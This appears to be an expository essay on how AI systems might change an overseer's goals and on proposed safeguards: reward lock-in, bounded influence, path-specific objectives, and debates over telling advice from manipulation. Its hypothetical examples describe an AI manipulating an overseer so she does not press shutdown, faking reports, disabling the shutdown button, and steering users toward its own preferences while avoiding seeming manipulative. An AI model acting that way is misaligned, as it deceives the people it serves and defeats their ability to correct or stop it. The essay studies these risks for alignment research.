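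In another example, an AI system can recommend conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them but would always want them if he became a believer. The first recommendation is worth −100 to him as he is, and each later one is worth +100 to him as a believer. If the AI scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, converting him has a positive total score once there are at least three steps. If it scores every moment by what he wants at the end, converting him is best even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time resemble the first method, and that the standard way of training language models on people's ratings resembles the second, since people rate an answer after reading it.

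Scoring outcomes by Bob's starting goal protects him if he starts as a skeptic. But if he starts as a believer, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

Serving a person's starting goal can also change that goal. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant can motivate him to start. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it, but an assistant that goes by his original ambition will keep encouraging him.

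A penalty avoids part of this problem because it covers only losses compared with inaction. Derek would never have become a poet if left alone, so an assistant under a penalty gains nothing by pushing him to become one. Bob the believer would have lost interest in conspiracy theories without the AI's involvement, so the AI has no reason to draw him back. A bonus would create both problems because it rewards the AI for serving the starting goal.

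Two of the alternatives that Carroll and colleagues consider also use the AI's inaction as a baseline. One scores the AI by the goals the person would have had without it. The other allows the AI to act only in ways that let the person's goals develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of their examples, doing nothing is the only optimal behavior under the second rule.

The next table shows the penalty for the console under three choices of goal, measured against a baseline of inaction from the start. The overseer initially wants a shutdown, and each entry is the loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

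| What happens | Judged by her starting goal | Judged by the goal she would have had without the system | Judged by the goal she has when she presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system manipulates her into wanting to continue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The system teaches her something true, and she comes to want to continue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| She comes to want to continue on her own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She would have come to want to continue on her own, but the system keeps her wanting a shutdown | 0 | 1 | 0 |

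Judging by the goal she would have had without the system works best, because it also detects a system that holds her back. But none of the columns distinguishes the first two rows. Carroll and colleagues similarly observe that changing only the story in Bob's example, and not the mathematics, can make the AI's influence look desirable, so the formal model alone may not determine the right objective.

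Their own proposal gives up on choosing. It requires an AI's behavior to be *unambiguously desirable*, which means at least as good as inaction by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every } \theta\in\Theta.$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of the AI's policy $\pi$, as judged by a person in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The AI may influence people if all the people they might become would agree that the influence was an improvement. This resembles non-obstruction, but the judges include people who exist only if the AI creates them. Bob the conspiracy theorist can veto a policy, and so can any fanatic that a persuasive enough system could turn the overseer into. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that meets the condition.

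Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either invites influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples, which are small and built to expose weaknesses, show that no choice among starting, current and later goals is safe in every case, but not how often an objective would go wrong in use. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which goals count when someone changes.

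### Was there a goal to begin with?

All these measures treat the starting goal as something definite that the system either leaves alone or changes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people's preferences mostly aren't definite in this way. From research in psychology, economics and sociology, they conclude that people form preferences partly by acting and using tools, and that they hold several kinds at once. An overseer might want to go home, want to finish the safety review, think of herself as someone who doesn't cut corners, and value other people's welfare. These preferences can lead her to press different buttons, so a designer who wants to record her starting goal has to decide which of them it is.

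When and how the designer asks about someone's preference also matters, because asking can help to create the preference. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people plan to be patient while both options are far off, then reverse as the moment of choice approaches. An overseer asked on Monday about Friday might sincerely want to stop the project and take the loss, but on Friday want to put off stopping, without anybody having influenced her. They also cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent.

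They add that societies change some preferences on purpose, through schools and addiction treatment. A smoker may start with the goal of having a cigarette, and few people would want an assistant to stop her doctor from trying to change that goal.

Kanwal and Tran propose that designers stop treating preferences as a fixed target and instead govern how AI systems influence their development. Changes in preferences should be coherent, be grounded in the truth, stay within limits that rule out manipulation, leave the person empowered, and have her endorsement on reflection. This describes what people want from a teacher or a friend better than any fixed set of starting preferences does, but it is much harder to turn into a penalty. If the system has already influenced the overseer, her reflection may start from the goal it gave her. To find out whether she would have endorsed the change beforehand,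 a designer has to go back to what she wanted at the start.

The four-goal measure avoids some of these difficulties, because the designer never has to ask the overseer what she wants or decide which of her answers to believe. It still depends on predicting what would happen to someone who began with each goal. If people work out much of what they want while talking to the system, the designer has to predict how the conversation would change someone who hadn't yet decided.

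## Penalizing influence itself, and telling advice from manipulation

A designer who doesn't want to decide which of the overseer's goals should count could penalize the system for having influence over her goals at all. The empowerment formula works for this too, with different things at the two ends of the channel. The sender is now the system, and the received signal is the goal the overseer has afterwards:

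$$F(s)=\max_{p(m)} I(M;G'\mid s).$$

$M$ is the system's message, $G'$ is her later goal, and $s$ is the current state. The maximum again covers every possible pattern of sending messages. The system loses reward in proportion to $F$.

### One bit of influence

Suppose the overseer cares about her customers, and the system can either stay silent or make a pitch for the project. If the pitch always converts her and silence never does, her later goal reveals whether the system made the pitch, so $F$ is 1 bit. If the pitch works half the time, $F$ is 0.32 bits, which is reached when the system makes the pitch 40 percent of the time. If the pitch works one time in ten, $F$ is about 0.05 bits.

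The penalty applies to the system's ability to influence her, whether or not the system uses it. A system that could convert her but stays silent loses as much reward as one that is about to try. It can reduce the penalty only by losing the ability, and some ways of losing it are worse than the original problem. Suppose the penalty applies in each of ten rounds. A system that stays silent throughout is penalized for 10 bits, while one that permanently converts her in the first round is penalized for only 1 bit, because nothing it says afterwards can change her goal. Making her so fickle that her goal changed at random every day would also bring $F$ to zero.

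The designer can remove these incentives with a baseline, penalizing only influence beyond what the system would have had by doing nothing from the start. The system then incurs no penalty for staying silent, but it also incurs none for converting her with the influence it already had. It is penalized only for building up influence. If a month of flattery turned a pitch that works half the time into one that always works, the system would incur a penalty for 0.68 bits of added influence.

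The number of bits is a poor measure of importance here, as it was with the panel of casing colors. A system that can make her prefer any of sixteen colors has 4 bits of influence, while one that can end her concern for her customers has 1 bit.

To detect influence that the system uses, the designer has to compare a person's goal with what it would have been if the system had behaved differently. Measuring the mutual information between what the system actually says and her goal, as effective empowerment does for a person's actions, can miss this influence. If the system makes the same pitch every time, its message never varies, so the mutual information is zero even if the pitch changes her goal every time.

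Kanwal and Tran do this in a constraint they call *bounded influence*. They give the example of a recommender system that promotes whatever people enjoy at the moment, shows them ever shorter videos and gradually weakens their attention for anything longer. Their constraint compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_t\Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all } t.$$

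Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$ are limits that the designer sets. Suppose the distance is the change in the overseer's probability of wanting a shutdown. A drop of 0.1 that lasts thirty days uses up 3 units of the budget $B$. A drop of 0.9 on the one day she has to decide uses up only 0.9, although it is far more dangerous. The limit $\delta_{\max}$ would rule out this larger drop. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula caps the distance, so it also rules out large changes that happen slowly.

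The comparison uses averages, so changes in opposite directions can cancel. If the system is equally likely to make the overseer a fervent supporter or a fervent opponent of the project, her expected preferences may not change at all.

The constraint also depends on the reference policy. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings, but in education they would compare the system with a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. They accept that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Choosing the reference policy therefore involves judging which changes are acceptable.

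### Companions in a dungeon

Researchers have built systems that measure the capacity of the channel from a machine to a person, but these systems reward that capacity rather than penalize it. *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) describes a computer-controlled companion for a simple dungeon game. The companion chooses actions by a weighted sum of three quantities: the player's empowerment (0.5), the companion's own empowerment (0.2), and *transfer empowerment* (0.3), which is the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player later senses.

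Transfer empowerment keeps the companion where it can be useful. A narrow corridor offers few places to move, so a companion maximizing only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of a room while the player walked on. With the transfer term, the companion followed the player through the corridor. Guckelsberger and colleagues judged the results by watching a handful of scenarios, so the results are evidence that the behavior can occur, but not of how reliably it does.

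In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), a hostile character that tries to reduce the player's empowerment also benefits from transfer empowerment, because it has to stay within reach of the player to do harm. Transfer empowerment is a channel capacity, so it measures how much access one agent has to another, regardless of what the access is used for.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, rewarded the capacity of the channel in the other direction, from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot can raise this capacity by staying where the human can affect it and by reacting to her predictably. They proposed this reward as a partial substitute for Asimov's law that robots must obey orders. At the four-button console, it would give the system a reason to respond differently to each button. Like ordinary empowerment, it would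 not protect the overseer's goal, because the calculation doesn't include that goal.

Penalizing the companion's kind of transfer empowerment would limit influence over goals. If the system can reach the overseer only through her senses, it can't influence her goal more than it influences what she perceives. But a reliable choice between two signals gives it 1 bit of influence, which can be enough to change her goal. A limit tight enough to rule that out would also prevent the system from reliably answering a yes-or-no question.

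### Removing the reward for persuasion

A designer can remove the system's incentive to influence people instead of penalizing the influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their examples include users' preferences and political beliefs. They train an agent so that it gains nothing from its effects on the delicate part, though it may still have such effects.

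A causal graph represents the situation with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if the arrows lead from its action to that thing and then on to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the incentive in terms of whether the agent's choice would matter if it could choose its effect on that one thing separately from all its other effects. At the console, the arrows lead from the system's message to the overseer's goal, then to the button she presses, and then to whether the system keeps running.

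A *path-specific objective* ignores any reward that travels along this path. It scores an action by the reward the system would get if the action had all its usual effects except those on the delicate part:

$$U_{\text{path}}(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\bar a$ is a default action such as doing nothing, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part as it would have developed under the default.

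In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. With the path-specific objective, the agent calculates as though the person were still on the path, so pushing them gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the water by accident, the agent takes the short path.

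The next table applies this to the earlier console example. The overseer is 90 percent likely to press shut down. The system earns 1 if it keeps running, is penalized 3 for each bit she loses, and loses only 0.05 for persuading her.

| Action | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Disable the shutdown button | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rewrite her goal | 0.95 | 0.05 |

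In the last column, the calculation assumes that she still wants a shutdown 90 percent of the time, whatever the system has said to her. Persuasion therefore subtracts 0.05 from the system's score and adds nothing. Any deduction is enough to deter the system from rewriting her goal under the path-specific score, whereas the ordinary score required a deduction of more than 0.9. The empowerment penalty is still needed to deter the system from disabling the button, because disabling it would benefit the system whatever she wanted.

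This handles teaching better than a starting-goal measure does. If an accurate history lesson changes what the overseer cares about, the system receives no penalty for the change.

The designer still has to estimate what she would have wanted under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trustworthy policy, applying a rule for how such preferences usually develop, or assuming they stay as they are now. The last option is easiest, but it misses gradual changes, just as a starting goal does when the designer resets it every month. Experiments alone can't establish the path-specific score for effects over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions about how the parts of the world affect one another.

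### Influence without a motive

A system with no reason to change the overseer's goal may change it anyway. Suppose it can write its daily reports in a dry style or a cheerful one. Cheerful reports make the rest of the team work slightly faster, which raises the path-specific score from 0.10 to 0.12, so the system chooses them. Over a month, they also lead the overseer to love the project and forget her customers, so she no longer wants to press shut down. The system would have made the same choice if the reports had no effect on her.

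Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions taken without a motive to change it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this with a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. If a person's goals are stable in this sense, removing the motive to change them is enough to make harm unlikely.

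Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. The persuasion experiments described earlier don't settle this, because the systems in them were trying to persuade, and stability concerns the effect of a system that isn't trying to change beliefs. They note that one counterexample can disprove stability, while proving it is hard and a matter of degree.

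Their second experiment is such an example. It simulates a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users click on articles that match their interests. Those who click become more loyal to the service, and every user becomes more interested in whatever the service shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

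Three versions of the path-specific objective reduced the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and none slowed training by as much as 15 percent. But interests still drifted, because people in the simulation always came to like what they saw. Even a service that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate service caused more because it kept showing people their favorite topics. The overseer is in a similar position if she tends to grow fond of any project she hears about every day.

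The designer also has to decide what to treat as delicate. If that includes the overseer's goals but not her beliefs, a system can still gain by faking the report on its customers, because it can earn reward by giving her a false belief. Treating her beliefs as delicate too removes that gain, but it also removes the system's incentive to correct her when she is wrong or to help her understand the report.

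### Why a good adviser cares what you think

Steven Byrnes considers this kind of solution in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, where an AI would give people information without trying to make them want anything in particular. He says the idea fits people's intuitions about manipulation and has much in its favor, but he rejects it because of what he thinks advanced AI is for.

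Byrnes thinks the most important use of AI is to discover true and important things and explain them to people. Someone who explains a surprising idea well notices where the listener is confused and keeps trying new ways to clear up the confusion. Byrnes wants an AI that behaves like "a disagreeable nerd" who badly wants people to understand. Such an AI steers what its listener believes and, since beliefs and desires are entangled, also what the listener will want.

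A designer could try to reward advice without rewarding manipulation. The system might earn reward when the overseer correctly answers ten questions about the report, regardless of which button she then presses. If somebody else chose the questions, the system would have a reason to teach well and little reason to steer her decision. This seems workable for a report on known risks. It works less well for the discoveries Byrnes has in mind, because only the AI knows enough to write the questions, and by choosing them it can also choose which truths she dwells on.

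Byrnes argues more broadly that there may be no precise definition separating advice from manipulation. People ordinarily tell the two apart by whose will they think an action came from. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does and she presses it, they attribute the press to his will, not hers. In doing so they treat a person's will as if nothing caused it, although biology, circumstances and other people all shape what someone wants. The better an AI can predict a person, the less use it will have for the idea that her choices begin with her.

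He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes notes that a famous book is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not *How to Win Friends and Manipulate People*. He fears that an AI with a desire not to manipulate and a strong desire for some outcome would judge its own influence the same way, slowly shifting people's norms towards the outcome and regarding this as helpful advice.

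Byrnes looks for a better definition and finds problems with each candidate. One candidate is that an AI manipulates a person when it pushes her away from what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. He thinks this is worth considering, but asks whether such reflection has a definite result and whether a person might go mad while reflecting.

Abram Demski suggests another definition, under which something is an agent if observers can predict what it will achieve better than how it will achieve it. This doesn't help with rewritten goals, because if an AI brainwashed Byrnes into wanting paperclips and he then made a clever plan to produce them, he would still be an agent. A general penalty for large effects on the world also fails, because good advice can affect a person's life as much as manipulation can.

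One commenter objected that deception, at least, can be defined without a mysterious free will, as telling someone falsehoods that predictably give her false beliefs and benefiting when she acts on them. Byrnes replied that he hadn't meant to rule out such definitions. He wanted readers to consider that manipulation might not be like a sock, which plainly exists even if nobody can define it mathematically. The commenter's definition fits the faked report, but not an overseer who believes nothing false and has stopped caring about her customers.

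### The wet sweater

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied with a reason to think that a precise concept exists. He argues that a general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into smaller problems and assigning them to different parts of itself. One part might make faster progress on its subgoal by overwriting another part's subgoal with its own. If this happened all the time, the intelligence could never finish anything complicated. The parts of a working intelligence must therefore have some way to avoid manipulating one another, and there may be a natural way to do this that very different minds would all discover. Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't identify it.

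Byrnes answered with an example in which he is going out in ten minutes and wants to look nice, but his wool sweater is wet. The only way to dry it in time is on the dryer's highest heat, which would shrink it. The part of his mind working on drying doesn't solve this by deleting his wish to look nice. Byrnes explains this by comparing planning to looking at a large painting, where a person focuses on one area at a time but sees it in the context of the rest. While he thinks about the dryer, the wish to look nice stays in the background and determines which plans appeal to him. This explanation doesn't require separate parts of the mind that respect one another.

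The next comment corrected the example. Deleting the wish wouldn't dry the sweater, but taking attention away from it might, and people do become absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, and said people later notice they have missed their real goal and learn from it. The only lesson he sees for AI is that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, avoid plans that would bother her, and learn from its failures to do so.

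Another commenter pointed out that a person who needs to buy food might tie a string around his finger as a reminder, but wouldn't seriously consider making himself vomit so that he'd be hungry enough to buy more. Both plans change what he will want or attend to later. People somehow tell them apart easily, which supports Wentworth's view that there is something to discover.

Even if there is such a rule, it may not transfer to the overseer. The parts of one mind serve a shared goal, and that goal determines which kinds of interference are bad. Taking attention away from looking nice, for example, is a mistake because it makes the evening go worse. The system and the overseer share no such goal, and the system might overwrite the goal she would use to judge the result. To apply the rule to her, somebody would first have to fix a goal for her, which brings back the problem of which of her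 goals should count.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Philosophers who write about manipulation have mostly asked how it works rather than what it leads to. On one account, manipulation *bypasses reason*, influencing people without engaging their ability to weigh considerations. On another, it is *trickery*, which leads people to make a mistake in what they believe, feel or pay attention to. On a third, it is *pressure*, such as nagging or guilt, that stops short of force or serious threats. The table applies these accounts to four ways of getting the overseer to press continue.

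| What the system does | Bypasses reason? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays soothing music whenever she opens the report on harm | Yes | Yes, if the report ought to alarm her | No |
| Gives her a false report | No, she reasons from it | Yes | No |
| Tells her every day that the team would never forgive a shutdown | Partly | Only if it is untrue or exaggerated | Yes |
| Uses only true statements to make her care less about her customers | No | Only if caring less is a mistake | No |

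The account of manipulation as bypassing reason seems the easiest to apply without an opinion about what she should want. A designer could replace the system's arguments with empty ones of the same length and tone, and check whether they persuade people just as well. If they do, the content of the original arguments wasn't what persuaded people. This test would detect soothing music and much flattery, but it would miss a system that argues her out of her concern with one real consideration after another.

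Advice is also harder to tell from manipulation when feelings are relevant. Suppose the system shows the overseer a photograph of an injured customer, and she is so moved that she presses the shutdown button. One could say that the photograph bypassed her reasoning, or that it made her grasp a reason she had previously understood only in words. To choose between these descriptions, one has to decide how much a customer's injury should matter to her.

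Trickery about facts is straightforward because a false report is false whatever she wants. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint requiring that the expected factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences never increase. The constraint excludes moral disagreement. But a system can meet it and still steer her. If the system tells her twenty true things about the project's benefits and nothing about its risks, her beliefs may become more accurate overall while her attention moves away from her customers.

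To extend the account from false beliefs to mistaken desires, we need a standard for judging desires. Caring less about customers is a mistake only if they deserve more concern than she now gives them. One way to avoid choosing the standard is to use the influencer's own, so that manipulation means trying to make someone feel or want what the influencer considers inappropriate. This works fairly well for a con artist, who knows that his victim shouldn't trust him. But a system that holds no view about what people ought to want can't violate its own standard, and one that sincerely values the project above everything would count as giving honest advice.

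The pressure account requires little or no view of what she should want. The designer compares how hard each button is for her to press with how hard it would have been without the system's interference. If she would press shut down as soon as the daily messages about the team stopped, the messages were holding her back. The designer still has to separate pressure from information, since the team might really lose their jobs and she might want to know that. But pressure leaves her original goal in place and makes her act against it. If the system has rewritten the goal, she presses continue gladly, so the designer has no pressure to measure.

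These accounts therefore handle the case in the table's last row worst. They can rule out particular methods of changing a person's goal, which would still protect many people, since a system that can't use music, lies or guilt has fewer ways to persuade. But none of them would rule out a system that used only true statements, unless someone was willing to say that the overseer ought to care about her customers.

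### By her own standards

The overseer could decide for herself what counts as manipulation. Several commenters on Byrnes's post thought that humans could tell advice from manipulation well enough in practice. One observed that changing people's desires with their consent is therapy or coaching. Another replied that people who consent to coaching are predicting that they will welcome the results, and that some later feel their coach manipulated them.

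A more detailed suggestion was to take an AI that follows instructions and tell it not to influence its user in any way she would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases so that she can decide. Suppose this AI also has a slight preference for pink ponies. It might report that it plans to keep describing futures in ways that make ponies look wonderful, and the user could tell it to stop.

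A skeptical commenter expected the AI to look for whatever led to the most ponies without seeming manipulative to the user at the time. She might accept each step as it came but reject the whole sequence if she saw it in advance. The AI could also steer the conversation so that she never asked the awkward question, or put someone else in charge of asking it. The reply was that an AI that truly wanted to follow her instructions wouldn't look for ways around them. This is reasonable, but it assumes the AI already cares more about her standards than about its task, and designers add penalties because they can't count on that.

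Byrnes has a related worry about letting an AI learn from people's overall sense of which interactions are good. That sense can change too, and an AI with a strong enough goal may change it. He limits this worry to the brain-like AI he works on and declines to comment on language models.

Before the system first speaks to her, the overseer could list the methods of influence she objects to, such as flattery, talking about the project after hours, and discussing whether customers matter. The system couldn't talk her out of these rules, because it would have no power to change the list. This would be a modest safeguard, because she can only list methods she has thought of, and some of her rules would forbid conversations she might later be glad to have had.
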